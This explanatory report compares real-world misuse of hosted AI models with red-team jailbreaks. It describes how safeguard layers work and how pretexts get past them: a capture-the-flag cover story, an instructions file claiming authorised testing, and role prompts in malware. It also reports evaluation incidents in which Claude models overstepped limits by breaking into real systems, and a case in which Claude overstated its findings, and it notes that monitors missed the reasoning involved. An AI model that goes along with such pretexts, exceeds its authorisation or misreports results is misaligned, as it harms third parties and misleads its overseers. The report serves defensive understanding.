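# Safeguard evasion in real-world AI misuse compared with red-team jailbreaks

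## What protects a hosted AI model from misuse, and what is a jailbreak?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google try to stop people from using their models for serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or running a fraud. A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects such misuse, from a model's refusal to answer to the closing of an account. Some people get past safeguards to do harm. Developers describe these cases in misuse reports, which are public accounts of malicious use that they detected and disrupted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases ranging from fake dating apps to systems for monitoring dissidents. Researchers also get past safeguards in the laboratory, to find weaknesses before somebody else does. The two groups do not always face the same safeguards, so a comparison has to start by describing what those safeguards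 are.

The safeguards a model can have depend on where it runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can filter and log the requests users send over the internet, and can cut off the sender. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work, and run the model where the developer can't monitor it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes the two by the access an attacker has. Query access lets someone send inputs to a model, while model control lets them alter the model itself.

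### One request, from sign-up to ban

Someone who wants to ask a hosted model how to find the computers on an office network that run out-of-date software first needs an account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), an overview of the protections around the company's Claude models, mentions defences against fraudulent account creation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, refers to steps that restrict access by high-risk organisations and in high-risk jurisdictions.

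Many users never sign up with the provider. They use an app from a business that reaches the model with an API key, a secret string that lets software use a hosted model at the key owner's expense. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI vendors document, found that OpenAI recommends identity checks on end users but leaves them to the business. The business can attach an identifier for each end user to its requests, so the provider can trace a violation to one person rather than the whole app. Anthropic makes these identifiers optional and asks businesses to scramble them cryptographically to protect users' privacy.

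The question about the office network then reaches the model, which may refuse to answer it. Developers train models to refuse by having people or other AI models rate their answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, calls this training the first line of defence but says it does not prevent all misuse. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter boundary between answering and refusing, which it switches on for accounts it assesses as higher risk.

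Classifiers are separate models that read a hosted model's requests or answers and flag or block harmful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a design with two. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the model's output as it streams to the user, so it can stop an answer partway through. The researchers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and forbidden content, so that they could create new training data when the rules changed without waiting long for real cases. The input classifier also catches requests meant to steer the answer past the output classifier.

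An answer may look harmless on its own but be harmful in the context of the question, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) added a classifier that judges the output within its conversation. It also runs a check that needs little compute on everything, and a more compute-intensive check only on what the first one flags. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. A fast classifier determines whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If it does, a slower reasoning model identifies which kind of threat the answer might serve and blocks high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activations, the numerical patterns inside it as it computes. If a pattern is suspicious, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful.

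Much of this engineering is needed because Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, without using too much computing power or blocking too many innocent users. Instead of refusing a flagged request outright, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's reply, and OpenAI may pass the request to a safer or less capable model.

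If the answer reaches the user, a record of the exchange usually remains. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may include requests, answers and classifier results. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, which can reveal an operation that isn't apparent from any single exchange. Its investigators also look for unusual spikes in an account's activity and compare their findings with outside evidence, including posts on hacker forums.

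Providers can ban an account with a worrying record, but they also have milder options. OpenAI may monitor the account more closely, restrict what it can do, or invite the user to apply for a trusted access programme, which gives verified users capabilities withheld from the public. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because some of the people it affects are doing legitimate defensive work.

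### What each layer can see

Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* lists much the same protections for its Gemini models: classifiers, safeguards within the model and the disabling of malicious accounts. The layers differ in how much of a user's activity each takes into account.

| Safeguard | What it works from | Usual field of view |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up and regional checks | Details about the user, before any request | One account |
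| Trained refusals | The request and the exchange leading up to it | One conversation |
| Classifiers on input and output | A request, an answer, or the two together | One message or one conversation |
| Review of logs | Stored requests, answers and earlier flags | One account, or many if the provider can link them |
| Account bans | The findings of the other layers | One account, or a linked group |

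OpenAI has a system that combines safety signals from separate conversations, and it widens the context of its monitoring for high-risk users. But the safeguards that apply to someone with a clean record mostly judge the current conversation. This leaves a gap that OpenAI includes in its own threat model, in which a user combines individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into a harmful whole. For example, a question about outdated software on one office network is unremarkable, but the same question about fifty unrelated companies in a week is a strong warning sign. A system can detect that pattern only if it keeps a record of the earlier questions.

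Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their requests and answers. This suits banks and hospitals but leaves reviewers few logs to examine. OpenAI acknowledges in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing safety checks for these customers evaluate each interaction individually. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* made 30 days of storage a condition of using the company's most capable models, on the grounds that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only across many requests.

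Many regulated businesses found that condition difficult to meet. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the company's response, a system that lets customers hold the records in their own cloud storage while automated systems search them for patterns across sessions and accounts. Until it is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention back on two of the affected models. OpenAI is building a similar system, in which its staff see the category and severity of an alert but never the underlying text. Both companies accept that checking interactions one at a time misses some of the most serious misuse.

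Even complete logs help only if the provider can tell whose activity they record. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a defence that tracks users over time. It assumed that each user has a stable identifier, such as an account, but warned that a determined attacker could rotate among several. The attacker's activity would then look like that of a few light users. Apps built on a single API key create the reverse problem, because requests from thousands of people can appear to come from one heavy user.

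### Jailbreaks and red teams

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that its safeguards are meant to refuse. Published definitions differ over which safeguards count. OpenAI's system card defines jailbreaks as prompts that get round the model's refusal training, and its jailbreak benchmarks test the model alone, with the production classifiers switched off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines them more broadly as prompts designed to bypass safeguards in general. A prompt may get past the model's training and still fail because a classifier blocks the answer before it reaches the user, so a jailbreak success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which safeguards were running.

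A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats the safeguards on most or all harmful requests in a domain. Developers worry about these more than about one-off tricks. OpenAI, for example, expects that an attacker pursuing biological weapons would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so a trick that works on one question would leave most of the project undone, while a universal jailbreak would work throughout. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks will likely exist for any model based on deep learning, and aims to make finding one slow and laborious. NIST distinguishes universality from transferability, which is an attack's ability to work on models other than the one it was discovered on.

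A red team is a group of people or programs authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, including jailbreaks. The programs are often AI models that write attacks against other AI models. A threat actor is a person or group that a misuse report describes as acting maliciously. A red team and a threat actor may send a model identical text, and the model has no direct way to check whether the sender is authorised.

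### When the text is innocent and the purpose is not

A network administrator and an intruder can both ask which machines on an office network run outdated software, one to update them and the other to attack them. The correct answer is the same for both. The intruder's request is harmful because the intruder does not own the network and the owner has not agreed, but neither fact appears in the request.

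Much cybersecurity knowledge and technology is dual-use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing by topic is therefore too crude. A model that declined every question about network weaknesses would be useless to the people who repair them. The paper proposes assessing requests on several dimensions relevant to the balance between attack and defence, and leaves developers to set their own tolerance for risk. This method is better than refusing by topic at judging how much damage an answer could do, but it cannot establish who owns the network in question.

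A provider needs information from outside the conversation to do that. Some of it can come from trusted access programmes. At OpenAI, security professionals can verify their identity, and organisations can apply for their teams, to get access to more sensitive capabilities. A longer history of requests can also help, because a user's later questions may reveal what the earlier ones were for. Without either source, the model can rely only on what the user tells it.

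### Getting an answer and getting an account

Refusals and classifiers are content safeguards, which act on what a user asks and what the model replies. Access safeguards, such as sign-up checks, regional restrictions and bans, determine who may send requests. Log review involves both content and access, because evidence of misuse found in the logged content can lead to a loss of access.

A jailbreak evades a safeguard on content, while using a stolen API key evades a safeguard on access. Someone with a stolen key may then ask questions so ordinary that no classifier would stop them. Much of the technical vocabulary does not cover this second kind of evasion. NIST's category of "misuse enablement", for example, covers attempts to circumvent technical restrictions, meaning defences such as safety training and a model's standing instructions. It does not include signing up under a false name,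 although that may also help a criminal.

Evading one kind of safeguard can weaken the other. For example, OpenAI applies stricter refusals to a high-risk account based on that account's record, but a user who returns with a new account may leave the record behind. Developers layer their defences against such failures, so that if one measure fails, another may still prevent the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth. Layers help most when they do not fail together, and OpenAI says this is why it trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

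Open-weight models have almost none of these layers. The developer has no accounts to close and no logs to read. The trained refusals come with the files, but a user with model control can retrain the model to remove them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on released models as relatively easy to remove and the spread of the risk as irreversible. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can add its own filters, but users can avoid them by downloading the model and running it elsewhere.

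Misuse reports describe three main tactics for evading safeguards on hosted models, where the full set of layers applies. The simplest is a pretext, in which users lie about who they are or why they are asking to claim permission that the text of a request cannot prove. Task splitting, which research papers call decomposition, divides harmful work into requests that each look harmless, so a safeguard that checks only one message or conversation is unlikely to flag them. The third tactic is to spread activity over many accounts, or use stolen ones, so that banning any one account causes little disruption.

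## Where does the public evidence on real misuse come from, and what does it leave out?

Most public knowledge of these tactics comes from the companies whose models the threat actors misused. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can read the logs of their own hosted models, and outsiders usually can't. The companies' misuse reports are therefore the most direct public evidence of how people get past safeguards, but they are hard to check.

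### The main series of reports

OpenAI has published misuse reports since February 2024. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the company wrote that threat actors typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models at different stages of an operation.

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and propagandists, published a first analysis in January 2025 and updated it that November in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). Further editions followed in February, May, September and November 2026. They cover misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini. They also draw on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that organisations call in after a break-in, so Google can sometimes see an attack from the victim's side. According to CyberInsider, the September edition describes a criminal who used a group of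 AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours.

Anthropic's first report, in March 2025, included the case of a firm that sold political influence campaigns. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, described cases ranging from the extortion of at least 17 organisations to a romance-scam bot. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, is about a single threat actor, GTG-1002. (GTG numbers are Anthropic's internal labels for threat actors.) Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and the copying of its models by rival developers.

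### How a case comes to light

Anthropic often explains what first led it to a case, and the leads vary a lot.

| Case | First lead |
|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group |
| Mass-produced political posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on its own platform |
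| North Koreans holding remote jobs under false identities | Public reporting, then private exchanges of intelligence |
| A grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily | A biology classifier, which blocked the request |
| A French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites | Anthropic's continuing investigations of influence operations in the region |
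| The GTG-1002 espionage campaign | The sustained nature of the activity |

In the last case, Live Science reported that monitoring systems had flagged unusual patterns that suggested automated chains of tasks.

The first lead may be a small part of what investigators find. The blocked grant application led Anthropic to a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions.

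Threat actors also identify themselves by mistake. The people behind three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location when they signed up, then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were. A French-speaking criminal who collected stolen passwords exposed the address of one of their servers. The advertising agency published almost identical articles on several of its supposedly independent sites within three minutes of each other.

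This kind of detection is more likely to catch careless users. Similarly, in biology, Anthropic treats openly stated malice as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated, because more capable actors keep each exchange plausible. A spy who works slowly and never mentions an employer is less likely to appear in a misuse report, and nobody knows how many such users there are.

### What the reports leave out

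Anthropic says that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. The number of cases of each kind therefore depends as much on the company's choices as on its users' behavior. Even if ten cases involved state-backed groups and one involved a petty fraudster, that wouldn't show that state-backed groups outnumber fraudsters among the users who misuse its models.

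Readers also cannot calculate the share of attempts that succeed from these reports, because the total would have to include attempts the provider never noticed and those by people who gave up after a refusal, who rarely become case studies. Anthropic does report that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian threat actor, but that figure describes only one persistent user whom Anthropic caught.

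The September report includes one count that is more systematic. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. This count gives a better sense of proportion than a few alarming cases, but it covers only activity that Anthropic could connect to those institutions, and it measures research projects rather than attempts to evade safeguards.

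Developers leave out some details on purpose. In its biology cases, Anthropic omits the names of institutions and countries because the people involved are working scientists whom it does not accuse of intending harm. Its August 2025 report labels its examples of an extortionist's instructions and ransom notes as simulated, so readers learn that the extortionist claimed to be an authorised security tester but can't examine the exact wording that Claude accepted. There are good reasons not to publish a working deception, but without the wording, outside researchers can't easily test whether it would work on another model.

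A provider also cannot see what happens outside its platform. Anthropic can watch someone plan an influence campaign and write the posts, but once the campaign goes live it has to rely on public sources and other companies. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local AI models, so banning the consultant stopped the design work but left the system in place. In Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired the rocket. The group came back within hours to work out what had gone wrong, which is why Anthropic believes the test failed.

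Even the evidence a provider has can be misleading about what an operation achieved. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings during the GTG-1002 campaign and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so a log in which a model reports a successful break-in is weak evidence that one happened. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, according to Anthropic, whose investigation confirmed only a handful of intrusions. Threat actors may exaggerate too. A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia had dashboards showing millions of views and other engagement, figures that Anthropic could not verify.

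A single provider may see only part of an operation. One Chinese studio used Claude to play thousands of fake people on its dating apps, a second model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third to make profile pictures. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

### The dispute over the November 2025 report

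Anthropic attributed the GTG-1002 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Many security researchers objected that they had no way to check this from Anthropic's report.

Public reports on hacking campaigns often include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' domain names, network addresses and file fingerprints. Other organisations can search their systems for these traces, and researchers can use them to test a report's claims. Anthropic's report had none. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited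 Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said defenders still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated or how often humans had to step in.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence, The Stack reported. LeCun had his own interest in the matter, since Meta had released open-weight models. Others wondered why Chinese government hackers would use an American company's model when the company was likely to notice them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that they may have wanted to be noticed, to send Washington a message.

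Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had chosen not to release them publicly. The complaint that Anthropic gave defenders nothing therefore doesn't hold for those with such agreements, but everyone else is still unable to check the claims.

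Klein also gave a more modest account of the automation. People had built the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part of the system, and they reviewed Claude's results before it moved to the next stage. Klein estimated that without the automation, the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. Anthropic's summary post for the report originally put the attack's speed at thousands of requests per second. The day after publication, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

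SC Media noted that major disclosures often come with government statements and third-party confirmation, but that both can take time because victims need to finish their own investigations. Anthropic's report soon reached Congress anyway. At a December 2025 hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the security investor Michael Coates said that the techniques may not have been new but that using AI to coordinate a whole attack was an important change. Coates was relying on Anthropic's own account, so his testimony does not independently confirm it.

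The critics had a good case. Indicators could have helped confirm that someone broke into a particular network, but they would not have shown what the attackers told Claude, whether Claude first refused, or which safeguard eventually caught them. That evidence is in Anthropic's logs, and to check it, outsiders would need access to the logs or an auditor they trusted.

The September 2026 report is more open. Anthropic publishes indicators for many of its cases, including domain names, network addresses and the names of fake accounts. Readers can also check some of its claims against public material. For example, an X post by Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, matches Claude's output word for word. Anthropic still shares some indicators only with the companies concerned. It gave Apple and Google, for instance, details of how the dating apps got past app-store review.

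### What the developers stand to gain

These reports are also publicity for companies that sell AI. Anthropic ended its espionage report by urging security teams to use AI for defence and describing Claude's abilities as crucial to that work. Google announced its November 2026 edition in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which also promoted a Google security product that uses Gemini. Anthropic says that, except for one case of model copying, none of the misuse in its September report involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. The safeguards may well be the reason, but a company would also want customers to believe this about its newest products. The claim also covers only the misuse that Anthropic found.

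The conflict of interest is greatest where a developer accuses its competitors. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which is a common and legitimate technique when the other model's owner agrees. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers of covertly distilling Claude. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, and says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude. It argues that covert distillation is a safety problem because a copied model does not inherit Claude's safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic also has a strong commercial reason to object.

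The general charge has some outside support. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory in the same week that accused Chinese AI companies of systematic, illegal distillation of American models. The advisory makes it less likely that companies invented the problem for commercial reasons. But it doesn't verify Anthropic's figures for each company, and the agencies may have relied partly on information from American developers.

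Some of the most useful passages in the September report describe failures of Anthropic's own safeguards. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to help produce a report on suppressing unrest, then agreed when the user tried again. In another, it complied over many sessions without any safeguard intervening. Anthropic has little reason to invent failures like these, so they deserve more trust than its statements about how well its safeguards work.

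### Evidence from outside the developers' logs

In 2024, Nahema Marchal and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, made an early attempt to classify misuse from press reports. They sorted about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024 by tactic. Most involved easily available tools and little technical skill, and faking a real person's likeness was among the most common tactics. News coverage has its own bias, because journalists can report only what someone outside the conversation notices, so they are more likely to hear about a fake video of a politician than a hacker's session with a chatbot. The study also predates the AI agents involved in many recent cases.

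Security firms can study misuse by investigating the attack itself. In October 2025, the security firm Volexity published a report on a hacking group that it calls UTA0388 and believes is linked to China. The Stack pointed out that the report included indicators of compromise, unlike the one Anthropic published a month later. Volexity was highly confident that the group used language models, but it inferred this from the pace and variety of the campaigns and from decisions that made no sense, and it warned that no single piece of evidence could prove it. Investigators can often establish what attackers did to a victim, but they may not be able to tell which model the attackers used, let alone how they got it to produce what they wanted.

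Occasionally, a security team and an AI developer both publish evidence about the same attack method. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team described a scheme it named CaptiveCrunch, which steals people's data and infects their devices. Two months later, Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group had used the same method on hotel Wi-Fi guests, and explained how the group had used Claude to build and run its tools.

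## How do misusers pass themselves off as security testers, students or researchers?

Misusers who rely on a pretext often claim to do work that really does involve asking alarming questions, and they can make the claim in a single sentence. Penetration testers, whom clients pay to break into their systems, need attacks that work. Security students study malware, and bug-bounty hunters look for software flaws that organisations have offered to pay them for finding.

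### Contest players and students

In one of the clearest public cases, which Google reported in November 2025, a threat actor linked to China asked Gemini for similar help with and without a pretext. The actor first asked for weaknesses in an already compromised system, and Gemini replied that a detailed answer would not be safe. The actor then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest on systems set up as targets, and Gemini gave information that could help someone exploit the system.

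The actor seems to have learned from this. Joyce (2025) wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a Google Cloud newsletter, that the actor kept using the contest story for several weeks. The actor used it when asking about attacks on particular software and email services, and about web shells (small scripts hidden on a web server that let an intruder run commands remotely). The actor also used it for phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or spread malware). Most such contests involve little phishing, so the story fitted some of the later requests less well than the first one.

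Google disabled the actor's accounts and other assets, and strengthened its classifiers and Gemini itself to refuse this kind of help. It also acknowledged that the same questions from a real contestant "would be benign inquiries". Acting on both points is hard because refusing the questions themselves would also deny help to real contestants, while a careful intruder can leave out any other signs of a break-in that Gemini is trained to detect. Google did not explain how it handled this, saying only that it continues to analyse the difference between benign use and misuse.

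An Iranian state-sponsored group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros, also known as MuddyWater, preferred academic pretexts. The group was moving from publicly available hacking tools to its own malware, and Gemini's safeguards hindered its research. Its operators claimed to be students working on a final university project, or to be writing a paper or article on cybersecurity. Google called these pretexts plausible but did not report how often they worked.

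The group then exposed its operation by asking Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the server controlling its malware, along with the script's encryption key. A student might submit a similar script as coursework, but Google's investigators could check the server address independently. Google used the information to disrupt the wider campaign.

### An extortionist's standing cover story

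According to Anthropic, the criminal behind GTG-2002, an extortion campaign the company disclosed in August 2025, claimed to be testing network security under official support contracts. The criminal put this claim in a file of standing instructions that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, applies to every interaction, so there was no need to repeat it with each request. The same file set out attack methods and rules for choosing targets.

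Some of what followed would have made sense for a tester with a contract, such as scanning for vulnerable remote-access systems. But Claude also analysed victims' stolen financial records to work out how much they could pay, then wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin within two or three days. Clients do not hire testers to extort them, so anyone comparing the cover story with the ransom notes could have seen that the story was false, without knowing who the user was.

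Anthropic describes no refusal in this case, so Claude might have agreed to some of the tasks without the cover story. Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this type of activity and a second detection method, and shared technical indicators with partners. The spies behind GTG-1002 also claimed to be doing security testing, but they also split the work into separate tasks.

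### The Mexican government breach

In a case from Mexico, a pretext came under more pressure. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found long conversations between a hacker and Claude while looking online for traces of recent attacks. Outsiders therefore learned of the case from the hacker's own records rather than from an AI developer's logs.

Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026) reported that the hacker claimed to be pursuing a bug bounty and wanted Claude to run a penetration test on Mexico's federal tax authority. Claude could not check whether the bounty existed, but it objected that the hacker's added instructions to delete logs and command history did not fit the story. It pointed out that a legitimate bug hunter has no need to hide anything and has to document the work.

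The hacker then stopped the discussion and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which Gambit says got past the safeguards. An Anthropic representative gave a compatible account, saying the hacker kept probing until a jailbreak worked. The bug-bounty story was therefore not enough on its own to get past the safeguards.

Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records* adds details from a technical report that Gambit published in April 2026. Getting past Claude's safeguards took about 40 minutes. Throughout the campaign, Claude still questioned whether the operation was legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to build certain tools. But Gambit attributed about 75% of the remote hacking activity to Claude, and counted more than 1,000 prompts that led to more than 5,000 commands.

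The hacker's later questions also fit the bug bounty story poorly. A bug bounty normally covers systems that the organisation running it has named in advance, but the hacker asked Claude which other agencies might hold government identities. This suggested to Gambit that some of the break-ins were opportunistic.

Anthropic banned the accounts and said that Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model at the time, included probes that could disrupt misuse. OpenAI's account is harder to reconcile with Gambit's. Gambit said the hacker asked ChatGPT how to move through networks, which credentials to use and how likely detection was, and that ChatGPT gave advice. OpenAI said it had banned the hacker's accounts and that its tools had refused the hacker's attempts to break its rules. ChatGPT may have refused the openly malicious requests and answered others that looked ordinary, but neither company has said so.

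The scale of the theft is also disputed. Gambit estimated that the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. The tax authority said it had reviewed its access logs and found no evidence of a breach. The national electoral institute said it had not identified any unauthorised access, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems. Gambit had a commercial interest in publicity, since it published its research alongside an announcement of $61 million in funding. These doubts matter less for the pretext, because Gambit supplied a transcript of Claude's objection and Anthropic accepts that the hacker eventually jailbroke the model.

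### Experts and manufacturers

Some misusers invent a role for the model as well as for themselves. In May 2026, Google reported that a group it calls UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert in analysing compiled programs. The group also made up research scenarios, which it used to look for flaws in TP-Link router software and in programs that use a particular file-transfer protocol. Google classes this as jailbreaking but does not mention Gemini refusing any requests before the group gave it a role.

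Malware can also use a pretext, without a person having to prompt the model while it runs. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program in the same report, contains a fixed prompt that gives Gemini a harmless role to bypass its safety filters. The program then sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen to find out where to tap. Google disabled the assets behind the program.

It is hard to tell how much of this role-play is meant to evade safeguards. Many ordinary users ask a model to act as an expert because they hope for a better answer, and threat actors have the same reason to do so. One Chinese surveillance operation in Anthropic's September 2026 report told Claude to act as a senior analyst serving the Chinese government, which revealed the purpose of the work. A classifier that treated every assigned role as suspicious would flag many innocent users.

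The same report describes GTG-17001, a threat actor in China who posed as an equipment manufacturer in the US defence sector. Anthropic believes the actor was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer and wanted to sell an anti-torpedo system to the Chinese navy. Claude helped write a specification for the system that aims and times the weapon, and parts of its software. It also produced a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and criticised each draft in the role of a hostile reviewer. The documents were in Chinese, which would be unusual for a US defence manufacturer.

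Anthropic found the activity through its own investigations and banned the account, but it does not say whether Claude refused any requests or whether the false identity changed any answers. The Gemini contest case is much stronger evidence that a pretext can work, because Google described the refusal, the new story and the help that followed.

### Why a false claim can work

A human penetration tester would expect to see a contract before attacking a company's network, and could call the company to confirm it. A model usually has only the conversation as evidence. It can ask for proof, as Claude did in the Mexican case, but a user who lies about having permission may also paste in a forged letter.

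A model that ignored every claim to be a security tester would have to treat testers and intruders alike. Checking whether a request fits its stated purpose is a reasonable compromise. If someone who claims to be a tester asks for help hiding evidence or demanding a ransom, that is a good reason to doubt them. But this check works best against people whose stories are inconsistent, and explaining the inconsistency in a refusal also shows them what to remove.

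True claims can also be misleading. Anthropic investigated a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The affiliate claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. In another case, GTG-10007, two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage operation were computing undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. These people could have told Claude truthfully that they were students or security researchers. Identity checks, such as those in trusted access programmes, can confirm who somebody is, but not that the owner of a particular network has agreed to an attack on it.

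Google compares pretexts to social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access. Laboratory researchers also use persuasion and role-play to get past refusals, but many of their tests start from a request that the model should refuse no matter who sends it, so any useful answer counts as a failure. When a user claims to be doing authorised testing, a useful answer may be entirely proper if the claim is true. Training a model to refuse instructions for a biological weapon even when the request is framed as fiction therefore does not teach it when to believe someone who claims to be a penetration tester.

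### When honest testers give a model false context

In 2026, people gave Claude models false context without intending to deceive them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag tests in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests. Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

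The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
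- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped after working out that the target had no connection to the exercise.

At first, Anthropic mostly blamed the faulty setup and the false information in the prompt. In September 2026, after a longer investigation that also uncovered a fourth incident, Anthropic said it had been wrong to make strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It now thought Claude had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly.

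Part of the evidence came from rerunning the models from points within the original transcripts with some information changed. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change much. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the incident, without the preceding context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

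Opus 4.7 was more sensitive to permission. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. This test usefully measures how information about authorisation affects a model's behaviour, but only for one model in one unusual scenario. It also used signs that permission was missing, whereas a misuser supplies false signs that permission exists. The test did not measure how often models turn away real testers.

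The incidents are therefore poor evidence that a false prompt alone can make a careful model carry out an attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. But the experiments with Mythos 5 suggest that once a model has settled on an innocent interpretation, even quite strong evidence against it may not be enough to overturn it. This is worrying because the contradictions in a misuser's false story often appear only as the work proceeds.

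False context can also mislead a safeguard that checks the model. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitors accepted this. Anthropic had switched off its usual cybersecurity classifiers to measure what the models could do, but found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

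### What happens when a filter judges the text alone

Pretexts are also difficult for classifiers because most people who claim to be security testers may be telling the truth. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests from different users who all claim to be doing authorised testing, and 50 are malicious. A detector that catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 45 malicious requests and about 500 legitimate ones.

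| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Legitimate | about 498 | about 9,452 | 9,950 |

The detector catches nine in ten misusers, but only 45 of the roughly 543 requests it flags (about 8%) are malicious. If the provider blocks every flagged request, it turns away about 11 legitimate users for each misuser it stops, and five misusers still get through.

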